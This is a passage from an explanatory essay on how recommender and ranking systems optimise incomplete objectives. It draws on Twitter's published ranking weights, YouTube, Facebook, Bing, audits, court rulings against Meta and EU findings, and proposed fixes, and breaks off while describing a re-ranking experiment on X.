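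El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender shows how misleading a good overall correlation can be. Users' stated tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure used to score the algorithm underestimates how fast. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the highest-scoring version achieves a satisfaction of 986, while the best available achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real products, but it illustrates why a test on old data can miss a recommender's effect on its users.

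### No contract covers everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a team usually can't avoid these problems by writing a complete objective, for much the same reasons that people can't write complete contracts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. The parties can't think of everything, and covering every case they can think of would cost too much. Some terms would be useless because no court could check them. For a machine, the equivalent is something the designer cares about but has no way to measure or teach.

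Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy, and the argument fits tasks like choosing a good news feed, which no one has completely defined, better than tasks like winning at chess, which the rules define completely.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, or because she would feel ashamed. A robot with the same terms as its objective has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can work out what a community would consider wrong, but a team can't put anything close to that ability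 in a specification.

Economists have found that when a contract can't cover everything, it matters who has the right to decide the rest. This is another reason for a specification to name someone with the final say. It is sometimes sensible to leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate when more information arrives. This supports Zinkevich's advice to start with a simple objective, as long as someone revisits it later.

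Economists also warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because such rewards draw effort away from creative problem-solving and other things that tests don't measure. For the news app, this could mean giving clicks less weight than their predictive power seems to justify, or leaving them out.

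### A different problem called underspecification

An underspecified objective leaves out something its designers care about. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the word for a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on data from other sources, even if the objective is exactly right.

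One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, the early growth rate is $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose early cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. This fits both $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$. With the first pair of values, about 94 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease, and with the second, about 51 per cent. More accurate counts of early cases wouldn't settle which pair is right, but studying how long patients stay infectious would.

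D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point for training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated images averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

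They also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera might get a better or worse model by luck.

Underspecification also differs from having training data that reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Any model trained to be as accurate as possible on those images would use the marks, because they reflect the surgeon's judgement, so changing the random seed wouldn't help. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may be good, but the usual test can't identify them.

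The remedies also differ. The news app's developers have to change its objective or limit how far they optimise it. The clinic needs what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, which check a model on particular groups of patients, on data from new conditions, or on pairs of examples that differ in one respect. If the specification lists the cameras that clinics use, the team can collect test images from each one before choosing a model.

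## What incomplete objectives have done in recommender and ranking systems

The invented news app counted one kind of click and chose between two kinds of article. Real feeds count many kinds of response and choose among thousands of posts, but their objectives omit things in much the same way. Published code, engineers' papers, leaked documents and recent court cases have revealed a good deal about these omissions.

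### How a feed gets its order

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that ranked its "For You" feed. When someone opened the app, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, roughly half of them from accounts the person followed. A neural network estimated the probability of ten kinds of response to each post, such as a like or a reply. The software then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

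$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{response }k\mid \text{person, post}).$$

Last, it applied filters, for example to stop one author from filling the screen. The table uses five of the weights Twitter published, but the two posts and their probabilities are invented.

| Response | Weight | Photo of a garden | Adds | Insult to a politician | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
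| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Mute, block or "show less" | −74 | 0.02% | −0.015 | 0.2% | −0.148 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Score | | | 0.253 | | 0.615 |

The insulting post scores more than twice as high as the garden post, although fewer than half as many people would like it. It would stay ahead until about seven readers in 1,000 muted it, blocked its author or asked to see less of it.

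Twitter's ranking system counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, but the company may not have thought replies were 27 times as valuable. It explained that it first set the weights so that each type of response would contribute about equally to the average score, which gave rare responses large weights. It then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve "platform metrics". X has since rebuilt the system, so these numbers are out of date.

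The objective of such a feed has three parts: the signals it predicts, the weights on those signals, and the measure the company uses to decide whether to keep a change to either. A response that nobody predicts, such as wishing one had gone to bed earlier, can't affect the score. The company's measure doesn't appear in the formula, and it depends on how long experiments run. A two-week experiment can't count the people who give up on a feed in its third month. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from a case against Meta, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's testimony that very short experiments were the common practice at Meta.

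### Clicks, minutes and stars at YouTube

YouTube once ranked videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began using watch time to rank them. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 company post by Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering leaders, but YouTube kept the change.

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a paper from 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin explain how a model can learn to rank by watch time. In training, each showing of a video that led to a click gets a weight equal to the time the viewer then spent watching, and each showing that didn't gets a weight of one. If YouTube shows a video $N$ times, $k$ people click and person $i$ watches for $T_i$ minutes, the model learns the odds

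$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N-k}.$$

When few people click, this is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing. Here are two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Learned odds | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 150 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Honest title | 50 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, and ranking by watch time puts it second.

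Watch time is also an incomplete objective, because a viewer can spend an hour on a video and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes a ranking system that predicts clicks, watch time, likes and ratings together and combines the predictions with weights that engineers tune by hand. Even with satisfaction signals included, engineers still have to decide how much satisfaction should count relative to watch time. For example, if a video is likely to hold viewers for an hour but earn two stars, they have to decide how far the low rating should offset the long watch time.

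YouTube's history shows that a company can improve its objective and accept a fall in its best-known metric, the number of views. It is weaker evidence that the company put viewers ahead of revenue. A site that sells advertising around videos gains from longer viewing, so it could probably lose some views without much financial harm.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping them find relevant content. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The goal is hard to object to as worded, but the point system that turned it into numbers caused problems. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described that system in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, using documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed.

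| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook also adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, but it had no separate adjustment for whether they enjoyed the exchange. Four long comments from cousins would score 120 before the relationship adjustment, whether the cousins were congratulating a couple on their wedding or arguing bitterly.

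Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. Staff of one party in Poland estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. The figure is doubtful because parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, but it illustrates a kind of harm that the points could not measure. A Facebook spokesperson told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

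Facebook's angry emoji provides better evidence. From 2017, the site's ranking algorithm counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post*. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

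The new measure also influenced which fixes the company would make. In 2019 staff tested removing a prediction that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook removed it for posts about civic matters and health. According to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other posts if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. A correction to a doubtful measure could therefore go ahead only if it barely lowered that same measure.

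### A fault that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once caused it to show people very poor results. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 paper, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report that two of the company's key measures rose, queries per user by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and more people clicked on the advertisements because they looked more relevant beside bad results.

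The number of queries is a product of two things that a search engine should want to move in opposite directions:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}}=\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}.$$

A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone who gets good answers should need fewer queries per session and come back more often. Suppose people normally make 2 queries in each of 10 sessions a month, or 20 in total. With the fault, they make 2.3 queries in each of 9.7 sessions, or about 22.3 in total. The company sees queries grow by 12 per cent, while people are working harder to find answers and starting to leave.

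Kohavi and colleagues wanted Bing to judge experiments by an overall evaluation criterion, a measure agreed beforehand that a team can calculate during a short experiment and that is a good guide to the company's long-term goals. For a search engine, they recommended making sessions per user a central part of it. Queries per session is less reliable because it falls when people give up as well as when they find answers faster.

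The bug is unusually good evidence about the measures because nobody could mistake it for an improvement. Engineers could easily tell something was wrong because the results were terrible. But a deliberate change that made the results 2 per cent worse would have raised the same two measures by less, and might well have won approval.

Sessions per user is a better guide for a search engine than for a social network. People generally go to Bing because they have a question, whereas a social network can bring them back by sending notifications. A diagram in an internal Instagram presentation from May 2020, cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, shows fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. A team at Instagram could raise sessions per user just by sending more notifications.

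### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Bing engineers could see the harm in the search results, but finding out what a feed's objective omits requires asking its readers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in February 2023 for their pre-registered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of about 800 Twitter users, they collected the top posts from the personalised feed and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see it.

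| Political posts that | Personalised feed | Latest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 62% | 52% |
| Are hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Milli and colleagues measured a modest rise in hostility, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Users also said the political posts in the personalised feed made them feel worse about the other side.

Twitter users slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, but not for political posts. Twitter's objective therefore seems to have reflected what people wanted fairly well on most subjects but poorly on politics. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this, just as an average error rate can hide a model's failure on one group of patients.

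The users were volunteers from an online research panel, and they took part a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, when the feed was changing quickly. People may also claim to dislike quarrels they enjoy, though that alone may not explain why they rated the rest of the personalised feed higher.

### Why people spend time on things they don't value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, first published in 2022, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is lying. Like some psychologists, they model a user as having two systems. System 1 acts on impulse, while System 2 plans ahead based on what the user values. If an item appeals to System 1, the user continues to the next one, regardless of what System 2 would prefer.

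A simplified, invented example shows the effect. A woman opens an app to see a message from a friend, which is worth 5 to her. Every item after that costs her 1 in lost time. After each item there is a probability $p$ that impulse carries her on to another, and otherwise she stops. The expected number of items is $1/(1-p)$, so her expected benefit is

$$5-\left(\frac{1}{1-p}-1\right)=6-\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

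| Chance that she carries on | Items seen | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

The company sees her sessions become five times as long, but it can't tell from their length whether it has found better items that she is glad to stay for. If she can predict how the evening will go, she deletes the app between the last two rows. A company that tracked use over several years would therefore have a reason to hold back, but only enough to keep her from leaving. At six items, she gets nothing out of the app but has no reason to delete it.

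She could also try to teach the app what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how hard that would be. In the model, System 2 decides whether to open an item, System 1 decides how long to stay, and the algorithm shows whatever it expects to produce the most engagement. Suppose a tempting video holds her for ten minutes on average and a useful one for four. If she opens tempting videos with probability $f$ and always opens useful ones, the algorithm prefers to show her useful ones only when

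$$10f<4.$$

The user has to refuse at least 60 per cent of the tempting videos. Each time, she gives up the small pleasure of watching, and she benefits only later, once the algorithm has identified what sort of person she is. This takes longer because many other users really do want the tempting videos, and the algorithm initially allows for the possibility that she may be one of them.

Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon will find it worthwhile to steer the algorithm, while those who don't will end up serving its objective. This horizon can be long, but even a slightly tiresome extra click can shorten it considerably, because clicking a button that brings no benefit is a believable sign that the user minds.

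The model's assumptions favor the company, because they include an algorithm that responds perfectly to what users do and users whose interests stay fixed during a session. A real "not interested" button may be less effective than the model assumes. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European officials found that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while.

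Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, extends the argument from one user to millions. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between predicting behaviour accurately and serving the human goals that the predictions are for. The mismatch begins when a model trained on behaviour learns more about quick, emotional reactions than considered ones, because the quick ones are more frequent and easier to predict. What the model then shows people affects their behaviour, which becomes new training data. Across a population, this feedback can turn small early differences into large ones.

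The best experimental support Lerman cites for the last step comes from MusicLab, a website where people could listen to and download unknown songs. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few became very popular, but the hits varied between otherwise identical copies of the site. Lerman says that quality predicted popularity poorly. The original researchers, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, were a little more positive, finding that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

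MusicLab used no personal data or machine learning, so it supports the claim about feedback better than the claim about impulsive reactions. Lerman also attributes political polarisation and teenagers' poor mental health to the same mismatch, but offers no new test of this argument and acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far social media cause poor mental health.

### Experiments that changed the feed and not the voters

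If engagement ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents, removing it should make them less hostile. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Among more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, they gave a random group a chronological feed for three months.

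Those people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and none of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably.

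These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that switching off a ranking algorithm for one person will soon make that person more moderate. They can't show what would happen if a platform switched it off for everybody, because people in the chronological group were still reading posts that politicians and publishers had written to do well under engagement ranking. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made the usual algorithm look better than it normally was.

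In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues report a later experiment in which moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 shifted some of their political opinions towards conservative positions. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, possibly because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, whose posts they still saw after it was turned off. If so, experiments that turn off an algorithm will underestimate its effect.

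A chronological feed isn't necessarily what people want, either. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who sits on Meta's advisory councils, says he tried one on Facebook, found it boring and switched back. His nonprofit receives money from Meta for such work, but his experience fits the Twitter audit, in which people slightly preferred the personalised feed overall.

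None of these experiments measured whether people slept less or regretted how they spent their time. An objective can leave out much that matters to users without changing how they vote.

### Overlooked or chosen?

Bing's objective was underspecified, since its managers didn't want poor search results. "Underspecified" describes a social network's objective less well if its managers know what the objective leaves out and prefer to keep it as it is. Lerman calls the mismatch "functional, not intended". The judge in New Mexico, Bryan Biedscheid, took a harsher view of Meta in August 2026. He ruled that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*.

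The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied partly on what Meta's staff had written. Several witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". In a June 2023 research presentation, staff acknowledged that teenagers had worse safety experiences than adults, and that the ranking of content for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

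Instagram's suggestions of accounts to follow are a stark example. If a man follows many children's accounts, an algorithm that predicts what he will engage with suggests more of them. The objective has no term for why he is interested. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers. This may well have been an oversight when engineers first built the system, but the company could no longer call it one after that document.

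TikTok also knew about some of its feed's effects. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group is the right way to find out whether a safeguard works. But when a company already suspects harm, its test plan should specify before the test begins how long it may leave millions of people without the safeguard.

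Economists and lawyers tend to assume that companies choose their objectives. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform's recommendations to differ from an independent adviser's. They include user welfare and safety, as well as creating space for advertisements, learning about users' preferences, keeping people engaged and making them dependent on the company's other products. Franck and Peitz also discuss how hard it is to infer a platform's objective from its design, since the same feature can serve several objectives.

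The documents in the Meta case came out of a lawsuit, and the State's lawyers had good reason to pick the most damaging ones. Employees also disagreed with one another. Researchers at Facebook opposed the weight on angry reactions for years before it fell to zero, so some employees tolerated a harm that was obvious to others.

If a team overlooked a harmful effect, a better specification or an earlier look at the results may be enough to fix it. If managers knew about the effect and accepted it, a specification is still useful as a record of who accepted what, but only someone with power over the managers can change the objective.

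### Where the law stood in late 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), a notice from 10 July, accuses Meta of failing to do either. The Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

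These findings are preliminary. Meta may inspect the evidence and reply, and the European Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a decision of non-compliance, which can lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is also still investigating whether Meta's recommender systems draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a comment on the July announcement, calls the announcement largely strategic and symbolic and its legal basis contestable.

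The case against TikTok over rabbit holes has reached the same preliminary stage. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, dated 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and focused on those that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos can seem harmless individually but do damage when repeated. A score that rates each post separately, like the one Twitter published, cannot represent harm from repetition.

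Officials told reporters they knew of no regulator anywhere that had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. TikTok had not yet responded when Martin wrote. It had called an earlier preliminary finding, about addictive features, "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

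In September the Commission also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Read literally, the word "solely" would allow a feed that gave 99 per cent of the weight to engagement and 1 per cent to a survey.

California restricts the data that feeds for minors may use. A 2024 state law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed, with some exceptions, as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a rule about hiding like counts. Technology companies have continued to challenge the law on appeal. The definition does not depend on what the feed maximises, so it could cover a feed that predicts which posts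 a teenager will later be glad to have seen, as well as one that predicts clicks.

The New Mexico case has gone furthest, but it did not change Meta's ranking. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers. In August Judge Biedscheid ordered it to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Biedscheid also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, required Meta to hide like counts on minors' accounts by default, and barred it from recommending a child's account to an adult. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

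The limit works as a guardrail. It comes to about three hours a day, within which Meta may keep maximising engagement. The court heard that the heaviest 1 per cent of teenage Facebook users in the state spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook.

The judge gave several reasons for not going further. The local broadcaster KANW (2026) reported that he repeatedly cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Infinite scroll and autoplay are common across the industry, so banning them at one company would have put it at a disadvantage. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*, he thought legislators or the executive should deal with such features.

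He also objected to the proposals themselves. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* quotes the order's description of the State's ideas for the algorithm as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Narayanan had testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals, include well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period. These are all goals in ordinary words, like "meaningful social interactions". A court can check whether a teenager has spent more than 90 hours on Instagram, but it could enforce an order to promote well-being only after somebody specified how Meta should measure well-being and what value the measure had to reach.

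## Writing and repairing the objective of a ranking system

Several platforms have turned ideas like Narayanan's into quantities they can rank by, usually by adding a term to their existing score. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which tend to publish what worked. Academics have also begun to re-rank people's feeds with browser extensions, which don't require a platform's permission.

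### Predicting the answer to a survey

Platforms other than YouTube also predict how people would answer a survey. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains about 4 per cent of the variation in actual answers.

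Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether a viewer would give a good rating, using the main system's existing predictions among its inputs. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low predicted interest move down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

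The change clearly improved what the survey measures, which may differ from what is good for the viewer. For example, betting videos probably match the interests of someone who is trying to give up gambling.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), another team at Meta, compared three survey questions. They asked some people whether a video was worth their time, some whether it matched their interests, and some how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Adding the answers about returning raised a model's accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent in predicting who came back the next day. Adding the answers about whether the video was worth their time made no difference.

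Bakhshi and colleagues then boosted videos whose predicted probability of a "likely to return" answer was above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent, but reports of bad content fell by about 1.4 per cent. The comparison of questions is more troubling, because a company that keeps only the survey questions that predict return will drop the one about people's time, and its survey will become another way of maximising visits.

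The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. "Worth your time" is such a low standard that most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5, so some surveys offer mostly superlatives as answer options.

The people who answer may be unusual too. Suppose half of an app's readers are keen, and 8 per cent of them answer surveys, compared with 2 per cent of occasional readers. If 80 per cent of keen readers and 40 per cent of occasional ones find an item worthwhile, the true average is 60 per cent, but the average answer is

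$$\frac{0.08\times0.80+0.02\times0.40}{0.08+0.02}=72\%.$$

The app can correct this by giving each answer from an occasional reader four times the weight. The correction fails if occasional readers who answer surveys differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes a platform that built a separate model of who submits a survey. The platform's complete system reduced reports and dislikes by 1 to 2.27 per cent.

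### Quality scores

A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. Paid raters can assign it, or a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule such as marking down copied posts. Cunningham and colleagues describe two trials in which the early results pointed the wrong way:

| Trial | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from a random group's ranking | About 0.4 per cent more posts seen after one month | Less activity after two years |
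| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

A team that judged either change after two weeks would probably have chosen the lower-quality feed. These examples come from leaked documents and a company's account of itself, and they show only that higher quality can eventually raise activity. If a platform keeps only the quality terms that raise activity, it won't protect people from harms that leave activity unchanged.

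Someone also has to define quality. One way to reduce disagreement over the definition is to base it on who engages with an item. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments were generally better when people of different political views engaged with them. This signal requires no panel of judges, but it could bury a post that matters only to a minority, such as news of a change to a disability benefit.

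### Estimating long-term effects from short experiments

Doctors often judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol because heart disease takes years to develop. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses this example to explain surrogate outcomes, which are early measures that stand in for later ones. Platforms need surrogates because most experiments last days or weeks.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of the later value of the measure a company cares about than its early value. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

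Two months isn't very long, though, and the experiments that run long aren't typical, because teams usually end experiments that have bad early results. Changes to content quality are also among the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list, so short tests are least reliable for some of the changes most likely to repair a feed. In another case, when Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year.

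Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. If activity on day 7 has usually predicted activity on day 60, a team could break that relationship by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that a few such experiments are enough to check whether a surrogate works.

Often a platform can measure what it really cares about, but only imprecisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the two estimated effects:

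$$\hat Z=a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y,$$

where $\hat P$ is the effect on a sensitive proxy, $\hat Y$ is the effect on the measure that matters, and $a$ is the weight on the proxy. In a Netflix programme where the proxy was clicks and the real aim was plays, the best weight on clicks was 52 per cent with 5 million people in each group, and about 10 per cent with 25 million.

Relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as experiments grow. In Chou's simulations, changes with no effect on the real aim were more likely to pass in larger tests, because those tests detected irrelevant effects on the proxy. Blending reduces this risk, but it can't help if plays are a poor measure of whether people are glad they watched.

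### Re-ranking towards an editor's mix

A newspaper may want its recommendations to reflect its editors' priorities as well as readers' habits. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS that does this without retraining the model. When each article belongs to one category, the method adjusts the probability that reader $u$ will choose article $i$ as follows:

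$$\tilde p(i\mid u)\propto\frac{\tilde p(c)}{p(c)}\,p(i\mid u).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share the model gives to the article's category across all readers, and $\tilde p(c)$ is the share the editors want. The software then rescales each reader's probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose the model gives light pieces 80 per cent of the total and the editors want 50. The method multiplies each light piece by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each report by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. With two equally active readers, the result is:

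| | Light pieces before | Light pieces after |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 95% | 83% |
| Second reader | 65% | 32% |
| Average | 80% | 57% |

The readers keep their different tastes, but the average misses the target by seven points. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge this approximation. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the adjustment to apply.

They tested it on records from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, with more than a million readers. Moving recommendations towards the mix of articles that editors had made available slightly improved predictions of clicks, while moving them towards equal shares for every category generally made the predictions worse. An older method, CaliRec, brought individual readers' lists much closer to the target. There has been no live trial, so nobody knows whether readers would welcome the new mix or skip the extra articles.

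The same idea can extend to personal values. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) weights values such as achievement and humility according to users' answers to a questionnaire or the sliders they set. But people may not want to see what they value. For example, an ambitious person may not enjoy a feed full of other people's promotions.

A ranking system's objective can consider only the user and leave out other people the ranking affects. *A Better Way to Make the Recommendations That Power Popular Platforms* (Blumberg, 2024) describes how Uber Eats used to recommend restaurants mainly to keep customers using the app. Popular restaurants could get more orders than they could handle, couriers could lose tips because of delays, and new restaurants could go unnoticed. A new system took all three groups into account. In a trial on 2 per cent of customers,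 more of them placed orders and came back, and the company estimated that using the system everywhere would bring in another $1.5 million a week. Those results concern customers and revenue, so they don't show whether couriers or new restaurants did better.

### Two field experiments on political hostility

The experiments around the 2020 election changed where posts came from or put them in chronological order, and attitudes hardly shifted. Two later experiments changed the ranking based on the posts' content.

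In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including support for partisan violence, social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

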